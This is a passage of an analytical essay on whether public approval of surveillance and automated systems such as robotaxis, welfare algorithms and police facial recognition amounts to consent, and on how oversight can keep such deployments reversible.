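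| French video analysis | 2023 | Extended to the end of 2030 |

If each provision and app counts separately, 15 of these 23 measures remain in force, seven have ended and Section 702 is in between. If the 14 permanent provisions count as one decision by Congress, two measures remain in force and seven have ended. The list isn't a random sample, so neither count can be used to estimate how often emergency powers last in general. But both are evidence against the claim that such powers never end.

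Emergency surveillance may be more likely to last if an agency still needs it for everyday work once the emergency is over. Intelligence agencies use Section 702 every day, and French police and transport operators can always cite another crowd to monitor. Health agencies had much less reason to keep tracing contacts once they stopped trying to prevent every infection. Public support doesn't predict these outcomes well, since Section 702 survived a large fall in support and governments shut down contact-tracing apps that most people had been willing to accept in principle.

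The apps also depended on people's cooperation, since a voluntary app stops working if enough people delete it. Nobody can opt out of Section 702 or of a camera in a train station, so people who dislike them have to persuade politicians or judges. But Singapore's compulsory system also ended, so cooperation can't be the whole explanation.

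## Does the same happen with AI that decides or acts without a person?

Support for driverless taxis in San Francisco rose by 23 points in under two years, similar in size to the rises that followed the introduction of road charges in Stockholm and Gothenburg. By contrast, automated checks on benefit claimants in Australia and the Netherlands did serious harm for years, but few people knew enough about them to have an opinion, and pollsters rarely asked.

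Both kinds of system can act on a mistake before a person checks it. A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, brakes and turns without anyone's approval, and a benefits system can send out a debt notice that no official has reviewed. By contrast, when a police camera using live facial recognition flags the wrong person, an officer is supposed to review the match before approaching anyone.

### San Francisco came round to robotaxis

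GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) has the best series for one city. It tracks San Francisco voters' support for letting "fully autonomous, driverless vehicles" carry passengers on the city's roads. GrowSF is a local political group that welcomes the technology. For a national comparison, YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2025) reports Americans' views in March 2025 on allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town. YouGov repeated the question that September, and again in May 2026 for *Driverless Cars* (2026). GLA's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026), a survey for London's city government, covers opinion on introducing autonomous vehicles in London.

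| Who answered | Date | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco voters | September 2023 | not given | 44% | 51% |
| San Francisco voters | July 2025 | 802 | 67% | 29% |
| American citizens | March 2025 | 1,109 | 25% | 56% |
| American citizens | September 2025 | 1,164 | 24% | 58% |
| American citizens | May 2026 | 1,112 | 31% | 51% |
| London residents | June 2026 | 1,053 | 29% | 42% |

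If the first San Francisco sample was about as large as the second, the rise has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance can't explain it. A national change in mood can't explain much of it either. In surveys by the motoring association AAA, reported by the car-pricing company Kelley Blue Book, the share of Americans who would trust a self-driving vehicle fell from 15% in 2022 to 9%, then recovered to 13% in 2025.

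Robotaxis were already on San Francisco's streets at the time of the first survey in September 2023, so both surveys measured acceptance. A month earlier, state regulators had let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides around the clock. City officials had objected, partly because the cars kept getting in the way of fire crews. Opinion may have dipped before the first survey, as it did before Stockholm's trial.

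The robotaxis also changed between the surveys. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up the service. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier skepticism to incidents involving Cruise. Some residents may therefore have approved of Waymo all along and supported robotaxis in the later survey because Cruise had gone, not because they had got used to robotaxis.

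Learning is a more plausible cause here than it was for police cameras, because anyone in San Francisco can watch a robotaxi stop for a pedestrian. In 2025, 30% of supporters said they were in favor because the cars are safer than human drivers, and 18% because the service is dependable or efficient. Another 12% called robotaxis the way of the future, which could mean enthusiasm or resignation. These answers are weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds. But status quo bias alone fits the figures less well, because strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%, and committed opponents should have been the slowest to change their minds.

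### What happened after the bad news?

Since July 2025, San Franciscans have had good reasons to reconsider. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of the city. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them by hand. Stalled Waymos also added to gridlock during the 2026 Fourth of July celebrations.

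No published poll has repeated the GrowSF question since the blackout. The closest is a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, republished by Mass Transit, in which 42% called self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. Among those who took a side, 70% were favorable, the same share as in GrowSF's 2025 survey. But the Chronicle offered a middle option, and some of the voters who chose it might have supported robotaxis in 2025 and opposed them in 2026. Opinion evidently didn't collapse after the blackout, but it could easily have fallen 10 points without these figures showing it.

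Riders kept using Waymo, which gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This is evidence about customers, and the record could come from new cities or from the same people riding more often. Waymo now drives nearly half of its miles without a passenger, so residents who never use the service share the road with many empty cars.

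The safety record gives people a good reason to support robotaxis. Axios San Francisco (2026) reports that a July IIHS study found that Waymo had fewer crashes than human drivers. Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transportation chief, has long doubted the companies' own safety figures. He also argues that robotaxis add traffic and so create the conditions for crashes that don't involve them. Comparing crash rates per vehicle would miss those crashes.

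Robotaxi policy in San Francisco has depended little on local opinion. State agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate, and they approved the 2023 expansion when about half of the city's voters opposed the cars. After the July gridlock, Mayor Daniel Lurie had to ask California's transportation secretary for tighter rules during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). But the state removed Cruise within weeks of a serious accident, so an operator can lose its place quickly when a regulator has the power to suspend it.

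### Does living with robotaxis make people like them?

National support rose by 7 points between September 2025 and May 2026, with a margin of error of about 5. Over the same months, the share of people who said driverless taxis were available in their city or town rose from 12% to 19%. If support among those extra 7% rose by 23 points, as it did in San Francisco, that would account for less than 2 points of the national rise (0.07 × 23), and most of the rise must then have come from somewhere else.

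Changing beliefs about safety may account for some of it. Between the two polls, the share who thought driverless cars would be good for road safety rose from 19% to 28%, and the share who expected their widespread use to increase deaths and injuries fell from 42% to 34%. But that second share was also 34% in March 2025, when support was 6 points lower than in May 2026. People who came to like robotaxis for other reasons may also have started to rate them as safer, so the polls can't show which change came first.

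People seem to view robotaxis more favorably where they operate. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* describes a January 2026 survey of more than 3,000 consumers, in which 52% of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. These figures compare places at a single date, so they don't show that opinion has warmed, as the headline claims. Waymo started in cities such as San Francisco and Austin, where people may already have been keener on new technology.

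Comparing riders with non-riders has the same weakness. *America meets the self-driving car*, by Batur and Pendyala, reports on a survey of 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026. About 72% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, against 21% of those who hadn't. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, found a similar gap using a stricter measure, with 40% of riders extremely or very comfortable, against 5% of other people. But nervous people are less likely to book robotaxis, so there would be a gap even if riding in one changed nobody's mind. Researchers could test whether riding changes minds by offering free rides to a random half of a sample and surveying everyone before and after.

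Batur and Pendyala also found that riders were about three times as likely to trust AI in transportation and to support public investment in it. Yet they were just as likely as everyone else to want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transportation and a way of taking manual control. Three in four Americans wanted each. Familiarity may raise trust in a system without weakening the demand for oversight, so officials who relax the rules because approval has risen may be misreading the public.

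Having driverless cars on the road hasn't reassured people much in Los Angeles, where Waymo opened to the public in November 2024. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* reports that only 9% of 1,280 county residents surveyed between February and May 2026 thought driverless vehicles were safe from accidents, compared with 19% for buses and 27% for private cars. Only 5% had used one in the past year. But 23% considered them safe from harassment or crime, a higher share than for Uber and Lyft. LAist reports that the researchers had only just added the questions about driverless use, so the survey can't yet show whether Angelenos are becoming more favorable.

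Texans seem to distinguish between operators. FOX 4, a Dallas television station, reported on a June 2026 poll by SAVE-US, an autonomous vehicle safety group. In Austin, 36% considered the vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Yet Austin also had the largest share who wanted Tesla's robotaxis off the road until the company could show they were safe (73%, against 60% in Dallas and 65% in Houston). The sample sizes aren't given and the group has a cause to promote, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Still, it makes sense that people who see several companies' cars would trust some more than others, and that a good experience with one wouldn't carry over to the rest.

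Better evidence should come from cities where pollsters asked before the public launch. Axios reports that 58% of Denver voters who had never taken an autonomous taxi said in August 2026 that they were unlikely to do so. Waymo began opening its service there days later. The London survey and a November poll in Toronto offer two more baselines. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that people there were willing to allow tests only with a human driver at the wheel. Repeating those questions a year after launch would show more than another national poll.

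### Benefit systems that few people had heard of

The public can't see a benefits algorithm at work the way they can see a driverless car. Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports a 2024 survey of 3,513 UK residents, in which 93% had heard of driverless cars and 90% of police facial recognition, but only 18% knew AI was used to assess welfare claims. Most people asked whether they support such welfare systems would therefore be giving a first impression.

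Robodebt is the nickname of an Australian scheme that the government piloted in 2015 and rolled out fully the next year. Officials had long compared welfare claims with tax records, but staff used to check the discrepancies. Robodebt automated most of that work and put the burden on claimants to prove that they owed nothing. It was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. The method was to take a person's yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights:

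assumed fortnightly income = yearly income ÷ 26

Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lose their job and correctly report no income while on benefits. The formula would assign them A$1,000 of income for every fortnight, including those without work. They would appear to have hidden A$13,000 of earnings and would receive a demand to repay benefits they had been entitled to.

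The public learned about Robodebt around the end of 2016, when claimants began sharing their debt letters online and with journalists. The government kept the scheme going for almost three more years and won an election in May 2019 while it was running. That November, when the government was about to lose a court case, it stopped relying on averaging alone, and in 2020 it promised refunds. A federal court later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found that it was neither fair nor legal.

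The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined records on subjects such as work, taxes, housing and debts to pick out people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it mainly in poor neighborhoods, didn't tell people that it had flagged them and kept the risk model secret. Campaigners sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked, and the government didn't appeal. The ruling didn't end the policy of linking records to look for suspects, and in 2024 parliament finished passing a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

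In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded money back, often ruining them. From 2013 it used a model to score applications for risk, and for some of that time the model raised the score if the applicant wasn't a Dutch national. Much of the harm also came from harsh rules, under which a small error could mean repaying a whole year's benefit. Journalists exposed the affair from 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

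No survey seems to have asked about any of these three systems both before and after people learned of them. General measures of trust are a poor substitute. Dutch trust in national politics fell sharply after 2020, but the pandemic had pushed it up beforehand. Elections are just as hard to interpret. Two months after the resignation, the prime minister's party came first again and gained a seat, but voters were also considering the pandemic and many other issues.

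Even a good poll might have missed the damage, because Robodebt's 433,000 victims made up less than 2% of Australia's population. If all of them had switched from supporting the scheme to opposing it, national support would have fallen by less than 2 points, too little for an ordinary poll of 1,000 people to detect. Everyone else could have kept thinking of it as a sensible check on fraud.

Victims also had no practical way to opt out. A claimant who distrusts an algorithm can avoid it only by giving up the benefit, so continued claims aren't evidence of acceptance. Someone who distrusts robotaxis can take another taxi, though they can't keep the cars off their street. Governments also lack one of the warning signs Waymo has, because a drop in claims would save them money, while a drop in passengers would cost Waymo money.

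None of the three cases supports an opinion ratchet, since there was no measured rise in support that could have lasted. They do resemble a policy ratchet, at least for a while. Most people didn't know enough to object, those who objected were too few to threaten the government, and in Australia and the Netherlands journalists, courts or official inquiries had to force a change.

### People accept help from AI more readily than decisions

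In the UK, concern about AI grew as its use spread. The Ada Lovelace Institute's survey repeated questions from 2022 about six uses of AI and found that concern had risen for all six, while views of the overall benefits were stable. The share who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72%, and 65% said the same about procedures for appealing decisions. The survey didn't follow any one system from before its launch, so it can't show whether the people who dealt with a system became more favorable to it. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people simply relax as AI becomes more common.

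The Police Foundation held three focus groups with 36 Londoners in 2026. Participants thought AI could help police search records, spot patterns and support investigations, but they consistently rejected replacing human judgment with AI and wanted officers in charge of key decisions.

An accompanying poll of over a thousand Londoners, in Public First's *Polling Headlines* (2026), found the same preference:

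| How should the police use AI? | Share |
|---|---|
| Only to assist officers, with people making important decisions | 56% |
| Extensively, including for operational decisions | 19% |
| Not at all | 6% |

A majority supported each specific use in the poll except predicting which individuals will offend, supporting judges' decisions and replacing staff. More than twice as many people worried about the police missing important information (36%) as about them using AI to analyze it (16%). Londoners therefore seem to be cautious about what happens after the analysis.

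Growing up with the technology doesn't guarantee acceptance either. Adults under 25 were the most opposed to police use of AI in general (52% against, 27% in favor), while over-65s were the most supportive. In YouGov's polls on driverless cars, however, young people are the most enthusiastic. If acceptance rose only because each generation treats the technology around it as normal, young people should be more favorable to both.

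A human decision-maker is also less of a safeguard than these respondents assume. In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials reviewed applications that the model had scored as risky, but they didn't know why the scores were high. A person who sees only a high score has little basis for overruling it. Surveys that ask whether "a human should decide" would be more informative if they also asked what that person should be able to see and whether they should have time to disagree.

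### Which version did people accept?

Companies can change how an AI system behaves without passers-by noticing, whereas a road charge or a plain street camera stays much the same unless someone visibly changes it. When 67% of San Franciscans polled in July 2025 supported robotaxis, they were judging Waymo's older Jaguars. In August 2026 the company opened its new van, the Ojai, to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko, 2026, *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*). According to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), the Ojai runs the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. It may well be safer, but the 2025 poll couldn't have measured opinion of it.

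The new version also has to drive in new places. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service had opened in 14 cities by September 2026. In 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove onto a flooded lane in San Antonio and was swept away by a creek. Residents could not have learned about that risk from the service's good record on San Francisco's streets.

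Shared software also makes mistakes happen at the same time. During the San Francisco blackout, 1,500 human drivers would have reacted in many different ways, and most would have managed to keep going, but the Waymos got stuck in large numbers at once. Years of good experience can therefore leave people unprepared for a rare failure across a whole fleet. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, sees an advantage in shared software because regulators can give a company one rule and every car will follow it.

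Robodebt was also a change of this kind. Australia had matched tax and welfare records for years while staff checked the results, and any acceptance the public had developed was of that version. Other changes are planned from the start. In Utah's pilot of an AI that prescribes acne treatments, doctors check fewer of its decisions as the trial goes on. A survey at the start of such a trial would measure support for an AI with a doctor checking every prescription, but a year later doctors would be checking only some of them.

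## Does approval after the fact amount to consent?

Consent here means permission from someone who knows what they are permitting and could have refused. People can judge a running system favorably even though nobody asked their permission, so approval after the fact isn't consent to the system's introduction. It can be a good reason to keep the system, but it is a weak one if people would have been just as content without it.

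### The case for counting it

People often judge a policy better once they have lived with it. When Bergen, Norway, put a ring of toll booths around its center in 1986, a newspaper poll found 54% against it and 13% in favor. Within a year, 50% were in favor and 36.5% against. One explanation, from a 1988 study cited in *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, is that the queues people had feared at the booths never formed. If so, part of the early opposition rested on a mistake, and it would be odd to give that opposition more weight than the later, better-informed view.

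Insisting on prior consent also favors the old arrangement, perhaps without good reason. Nobody asked residents to consent to a street without cameras either, and some of them may have been robbed there.

The law has a partial model for consent given after the fact. If an employee signs a contract without authority, the employer can usually ratify it afterward and is then bound by it. But ratification generally requires that the employer knew the important facts and was free to reject the deal. Stockholm's 2006 referendum comes close to this standard, because residents had lived with the congestion charge for seven months and their vote would decide whether it came back. Approval of police facial recognition is much further from it, because few people know much about how police use it and nobody has offered them a vote.

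### Preferences that fit what is available

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive if it shifts to fit what is available without the person intending it to. He was criticizing the version of utilitarianism that judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. If people come to want only what they can get, a government can satisfy them by offering very little. In the same way, a government could win approval for almost any surveillance system by making it hard to avoid and waiting for people's preferences to adapt.

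Elster doesn't dismiss preferences that change through learning, and he suggests distinguishing them from adaptive preferences by whether they last when the options change. An adaptive preference tends to switch back, whereas someone who has learned from living in a city keeps what they learned after moving to the country. Support for cameras that comes from learning should therefore last after the cameras are removed.

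People can't easily tell which of these has happened to them. Many of the Stockholm residents studied in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* didn't notice that their view had changed, so they could hardly say whether evidence had changed it.

### Silence as consent

When officials have no poll to cite, they sometimes point out that hardly anyone has complained. This argument relies on tacit consent, which people give through their conduct instead of their words. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that even someone traveling on a country's highways tacitly consents to obey its government. David Hume replied that one might as well say that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by staying aboard, when his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

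The American philosopher A. John Simmons, who wrote the best-known modern critique of tacit consent theory, accepts that silence can sometimes express consent. Suppose the head of a company board proposes moving the next meeting, asks for objections and waits. If nobody speaks, the board has agreed. Simmons argues that silence counts as consent here because the members know they are being asked for it, have a reasonable time to object and know when that time ends. Objecting is also easy and does them little harm.

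Walking past a police sign about facial recognition meets few of these conditions. People can learn from the sign that the cameras are there, but nobody asks for their agreement. They can refuse only by taking another route, but nobody records that as an objection, and residents of the street don't have that option. Staying silent out of resignation doesn't meet the conditions either.

Simmons also distinguishes consent, which is an act, from approval, which is an attitude. You can be glad that a neighbor cut down your dying tree without having authorized it. So even a perfectly accurate poll of approval would not measure consent.

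Very little government meets so strict a standard. Simmons himself concludes that most citizens have never consented to their state, so police cameras would fail it for much the same reason as taxes. Defenders of a camera scheme can fairly reply that it can't need every resident's permission, because then any one person could block it. A more realistic question is whether the public as a whole has endorsed the system. Approval is relevant to that, but it counts for less if people would have approved of whatever was in place.

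### Would people also have approved of having no system?

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to check for status quo bias. They apply it to people who think that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall. The test is to ask them whether lowering intelligence would also be bad. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it. If they can't, they may be favoring the present level only because it is the status quo.

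Researchers asked two groups of electricity customers in California to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group already had much more reliable service than the other. Of the customers with the more reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service. A power company that counted each group's answers as consent could have claimed consent for both arrangements. The groups may have differed in other ways, but it would take a large difference to produce such opposite answers.

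The same comparison works for surveillance if surveys measure two things:

K = share of people who would keep the system where it is running

I = share of people who would introduce it where it is not running

If K and I are both above 50%, a majority supports the system whether or not it is already in place. If K is above 50% and I is below it, a majority supports whichever arrangement is already in place, so its approval is weak evidence of which one the public would choose. The gap between K and I shows how much of the support depends on the system already being in place.

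In surveys about Gothenburg's camera-enforced congestion charge, I was 33% just before the launch and K was 50% a year later, leaving out the undecided. So at least a third of the later supporters (17 of every 50) would not have voted for the charge at first. If 50% support counts as consent to the charge, then the 67% who opposed it before the launch gave stronger consent to not having it.

A gap between K and I can also come from learning, which would be a good reason for people to change their minds. That is hard to argue in Gothenburg, where Börjesson and colleagues traced the rise in support mainly to status quo bias, not to unexpected benefits. The case for learning is stronger in Stockholm, where voters backed the charge while the roads were free to use again.

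Some people who fail the test have a good reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of switching can justify keeping an inferior arrangement. In their example, the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Similarly, a Gothenburg resident could have opposed the charge in 2012 but wanted to keep it in 2013 because transport projects now depended on the money. That view is rational, but it isn't consent to the original decision. If it were, a government could get consent for anything by making it expensive to undo. Pollsters could remove most of this effect by asking whether people would buy the system again, at full price, once the present equipment wears out.

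The reversal test has other limits. Clarke (2016) argues that it needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way to answer its challenge, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. The test also deals only with consequences, because Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some actions are wrong regardless of their results. A camera scheme could therefore pass the test and still violate someone's rights.

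Trials that move from place to place would be a good way to run the test properly. In February 2026 the British Transport Police began testing live facial recognition at railway stations, with cameras due to rotate between London stations until November. Researchers could have surveyed passengers at each station before the cameras arrived, during their stay and after they left. The first two surveys would give I and K, and the third would show whether any gain in support survived the cameras' removal. Elster would expect it to survive if people had learned something.

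This trial would also have made it easier to rule out that passengers learned from successful matches. Jaffer's *Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout as Met and BTP trial* reports that after six months no alert had led to a confirmed match, which the police put down to a deliberately high threshold. But officers made 13 arrests during the deployments without the technology's help, and crime fell while they were there, so passengers could easily have credited the cameras for what the officers did.

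### Deciding first and explaining later

A government might accept all of this and still act first, believing that people stop caring how a decision was made once they see the results. Researchers in Gothenburg had a similar hypothesis, that a fair process would affect support for the charge only before it began. After that, they expected trust in the agencies running the charge to matter more than trust in political institutions in general. They asked residents, both before and after the launch, how democratic, open and fair the decision-making had been.

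In the study, acceptance rose most among people who felt that the environment had improved or that the charge was fairer than they had expected, and it fell significantly among those who felt the opposite. This is compatible with the finding that benefits didn't drive the overall rise, because pleasant and unpleasant surprises can cancel out across a city. Coming to like the charge may also have led some people to think the air was cleaner.

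Later work suggests that the process behind a policy still matters after the policy is introduced. Jagers, Matti and Nordblom (2019), in *The evolution of public policy attitudes*, followed the same people through three phases of Gothenburg's congestion charge. Support in each phase depended on how legitimate people found the policy and the way politicians had made it, both at the time and in earlier phases. A government that skips consultation may therefore have less public support even after the system is running.

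Gothenburg's politicians had taken that risk. Hysing (2015), in *Citizen participation or representative government*, found that they relied on broad support in the city council and neglected or actively opposed public consultation and local referendums. Hysing thought the public might come to accept the congestion charge over time, but warned that the process could undermine trust in democratic institutions. Residents eventually got a referendum, but it was only advisory, so the charge could stay in place despite the result.

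Researchers disagree about how much a better process would have helped. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues argue that governments can gain little acceptance by improving their procedures, because people care much more about whether they like the outcome. Grimes (2006), in *Organizing consent*, used panel data from a large land-use dispute in Sweden and found that people who thought the process was fair were more willing to accept the decision. Both can be right, because Esaiasson and colleagues are writing about the procedures a government uses, while Grimes measured perceived fairness, which a government can't fully control. The review *Minsta möjliga motstånd* (Harring and Jagers, 2025) finds some support in climate policy research for the view that acceptance is higher when citizens feel they took part in the decision.

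Explaining a decision afterward seems to make people more accepting of it. *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson, 2023) reports two experiments in which 6,615 people in Sweden read about a fictional school closure. In the second experiment, participants imagined that their own child went to the school. They were more accepting if the authorities had talked with parents before deciding, and also if the authorities told parents directly about the decision, explained what the closure would achieve and let them help decide how to carry it out. These later steps increased acceptance whether or not the authorities had consulted parents first.

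De Fine Licht and colleagues acknowledge that people may react less calmly when a real school closes. But if the result carries over to surveillance, a government that acts first can recover some acceptance by explaining its decision well. We therefore couldn't infer from high acceptance that the government had ever asked people what they wanted.

### Supporting a system and wanting a say in it

British polls on facial recognition show that many people want both the technology and a say in how it is used. In a 2026 Opinium poll of Londoners, 70% supported police use and 72% wanted the public to have a say, so at least 42% (70 + 72 − 100), or three in five supporters, held both views. The two views are compatible, just as a patient can agree with a surgeon's plan and still expect the surgeon to ask before operating.

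Much of the support was also conditional. According to Jaffer, more than half of the Londoners said police should use facial recognition only where there is a clear public benefit and strong safeguards. Their approval covers the vans and cameras now in use only if those have strong safeguards.

The figures for Britain as a whole are similar. In *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught by 'Big Brother' facial*, McDonald (2026) reports that 69% of 2,000 adults wanted a say in how the technology is rolled out. Although 57% saw it as a step toward a surveillance state, 54% agreed that people who haven't committed a crime shouldn't worry about police using it, so at least 11% held both views.

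Face Int, a biometric security company, commissioned the polling. Its chief executive used the results to argue that organizations need to consult the public, so the company wasn't simply looking for good news about facial recognition. A bigger weakness is that almost anyone would agree to having "a say", which could mean a binding vote, a consultation or a survey like this one. Asking whether people would delay the rollout by a year to hold a local vote would reveal more. Even so, officials can't use the 70% as evidence that the public is content to let the police decide.

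### Whose approval counts?

A citywide average can hide the people who bear most of the cost. In February 2016, Bergen raised its rush-hour toll from 25 to 45 kroner and cut the toll at other times to 19. Drivers' total delay fell by more than 7,000 hours a day. But *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging* found no overall rise in support across five surveys of about 600 residents each. People tended to be more favorable in boroughs where delays had fallen more. Local media coverage suggested that the opposition came from the outer boroughs, where residents said they paid much of the cost and got little of the public transport the toll funded. A protest movement called "Enough is enough!" planned to run for the city council.

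Surveillance can divide a city in the same way. Black Londoners have been less supportive of live facial recognition than Londoners overall, and people who expect the police to stop them have more to fear from a false match. If 77% of a city approves, the other 23% may include many of the people the cameras affect most. Even if all of those people objected, the total would barely change.

A majority also can't give up a right on behalf of someone else. A resident can let the police search their home without a warrant, but their neighbors can't, however many of them agree. Objectors don't always have a veto, though, because the European Convention on Human Rights allows governments to interfere with private life without consent if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary for one of the purposes it lists, such as preventing crime. Public support may help a government pass the law,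 but it can't make the interference necessary. For instance, the Dutch court's objection that outsiders couldn't check how SyRI worked would have been just as valid if most of the country had approved of it.

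## When must oversight come for a deployment to stay reversible?

A deployment is easiest to keep reversible if governments review it before they sign a contract. They also have to review it later, because nobody can foresee everything a system will do. In late 2026, Britain still had no specific law on police facial recognition, although 14 forces had used the live version. The EU had just postponed its checks on most high-risk AI systems until at least December 2027.

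### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply. That means asking how long a mistake would go unnoticed, how much harm it would do in the meantime, and how much time and money it would take to fix. Australia's Robodebt scheme was slow to fix, as the government kept using the faulty method for almost three years after claimants exposed it.

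The dilemma describes a tendency, and late change is sometimes cheap, as it was when Tempe, Arizona, gave up its license plate readers.

### What makes a system hard to remove?

The most visible cost of reversing a deployment comes from contracts. After Houston voted to end its red-light cameras in 2010, the camera company went to court because its contract had years to run. The city switched the cameras back on for a few weeks in 2011, turned them off again and eventually paid $4.8 million to settle.

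Stored data can outlast the equipment that collected it. A city can take down a camera in a day, but it can't recall records that other agencies or companies have copied. Software may also have been trained on the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete both users' pictures and the facial recognition models it had built from them.

If an agency has dismissed the people who used to do the work, it has to hire and train replacements before it can switch a system off. Staff who stayed may be out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centers did without AI. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine there and in 22.4% afterward. The study had no control group,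 so something else could explain the drop.

Other organizations can also come to depend on a system, as when police and courts get used to having camera footage as evidence. And status quo bias can lead the public to accept whatever is already in place.

These costs can make it sensible to keep a system that a city should never have bought. Suppose a system does $100,000 more harm than good each year and has five years left to run. Removing it would avoid $500,000 of harm, so the city should remove it if removal costs $50,000. But if removal costs $600,000 because the city has dismissed staff and signed a longer contract, keeping the system is cheaper. Early oversight can keep the cost of removal low even before anyone can tell whether the system is any good.

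### Before purchase

In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ordinance also required departments to get the board's approval before acquiring other surveillance technology. Several American cities have similar approval rules, often based on a model law that the ACLU promotes.

San Francisco's facial recognition ban had gaps. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches for them, though none produced a match. The ban was also so broad at first that it covered city-issued iPhones that unlock with facial recognition, and supervisors had to amend it within months.

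In March 2024, about 54% of San Francisco voters approved Proposition E, which lets police start using a new surveillance tool and submit a policy for it within a year. By the time supervisors consider the policy, officers may have built the tool into their routines. The measure also loosened the rules on car chases and cut police paperwork, so the vote isn't a clear verdict on surveillance, but it shows that voters can reverse early controls too.

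Councils that must approve purchases in advance may still refuse few of them. San Diego's council approved license plate readers under its surveillance ordinance in 2023, then shut them off three years later. The ordinance also required yearly reports, which gave the council regular occasions to reconsider.

Councils also need to know what they are approving. *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined surveillance ordinances in Seattle and five other cities. It found that in some cases, government employees didn't realize that the technology they were reporting on relied on algorithms or machine learning. A council that approves "cameras" based on such a report may not learn about the software until later.

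### A trial that stops before the vote

Stockholm ran a full-scale trial of its congestion charge and stopped charging before the referendum in September 2006. The charge would have stayed off if nobody had acted after the vote, so supporters had to win a decision to bring it back. In most trials, the measure continues unless opponents win a decision to stop it.

Residents had experienced the charge by the time they narrowly voted to keep it. But the government had already paid for the equipment, so keeping the charge looked cheaper than it had at the outset. Holding a vote after a trial also requires someone to decide whose votes count. Several neighboring municipalities held their own votes, in which most people opposed the charge, but the national government kept it.

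### End dates and repeat votes

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. When the Patriot Act's 16 temporary provisions, a similar power added in 2004 and Section 702 reached their first end dates, Congress renewed them or made them permanent. Only four of these 18 have lapsed since.

Britain's Parliament similarly passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days of the Birmingham pub bombings in 1974, and kept renewing or re-enacting the temporary powers until a permanent law replaced them in 2000. In Canada, the House of Commons let two anti-terrorism powers from 2001 expire in 2007, by a vote of 159 to 124. One let police detain people to prevent an attack, and the other let judges compel people to answer questions about terrorism. Parliament brought both back in 2013.

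These are well-known cases, not a random sample, so they can't give a general renewal rate. But they suggest that lawmakers usually renew security powers at least once. Even if a power is renewed, an end date may be useful as a chance to add safeguards or demand evidence.

Texas applies a stronger version to its state agencies. A commission reviews each agency before its end date, and the agency closes unless the legislature passes a law to keep it. Texas has abolished about 40 agencies outright since 1977, but most of those it reviews survive, often with changes. Closing a licensing board is also politically easier than ending a counterterrorism power.

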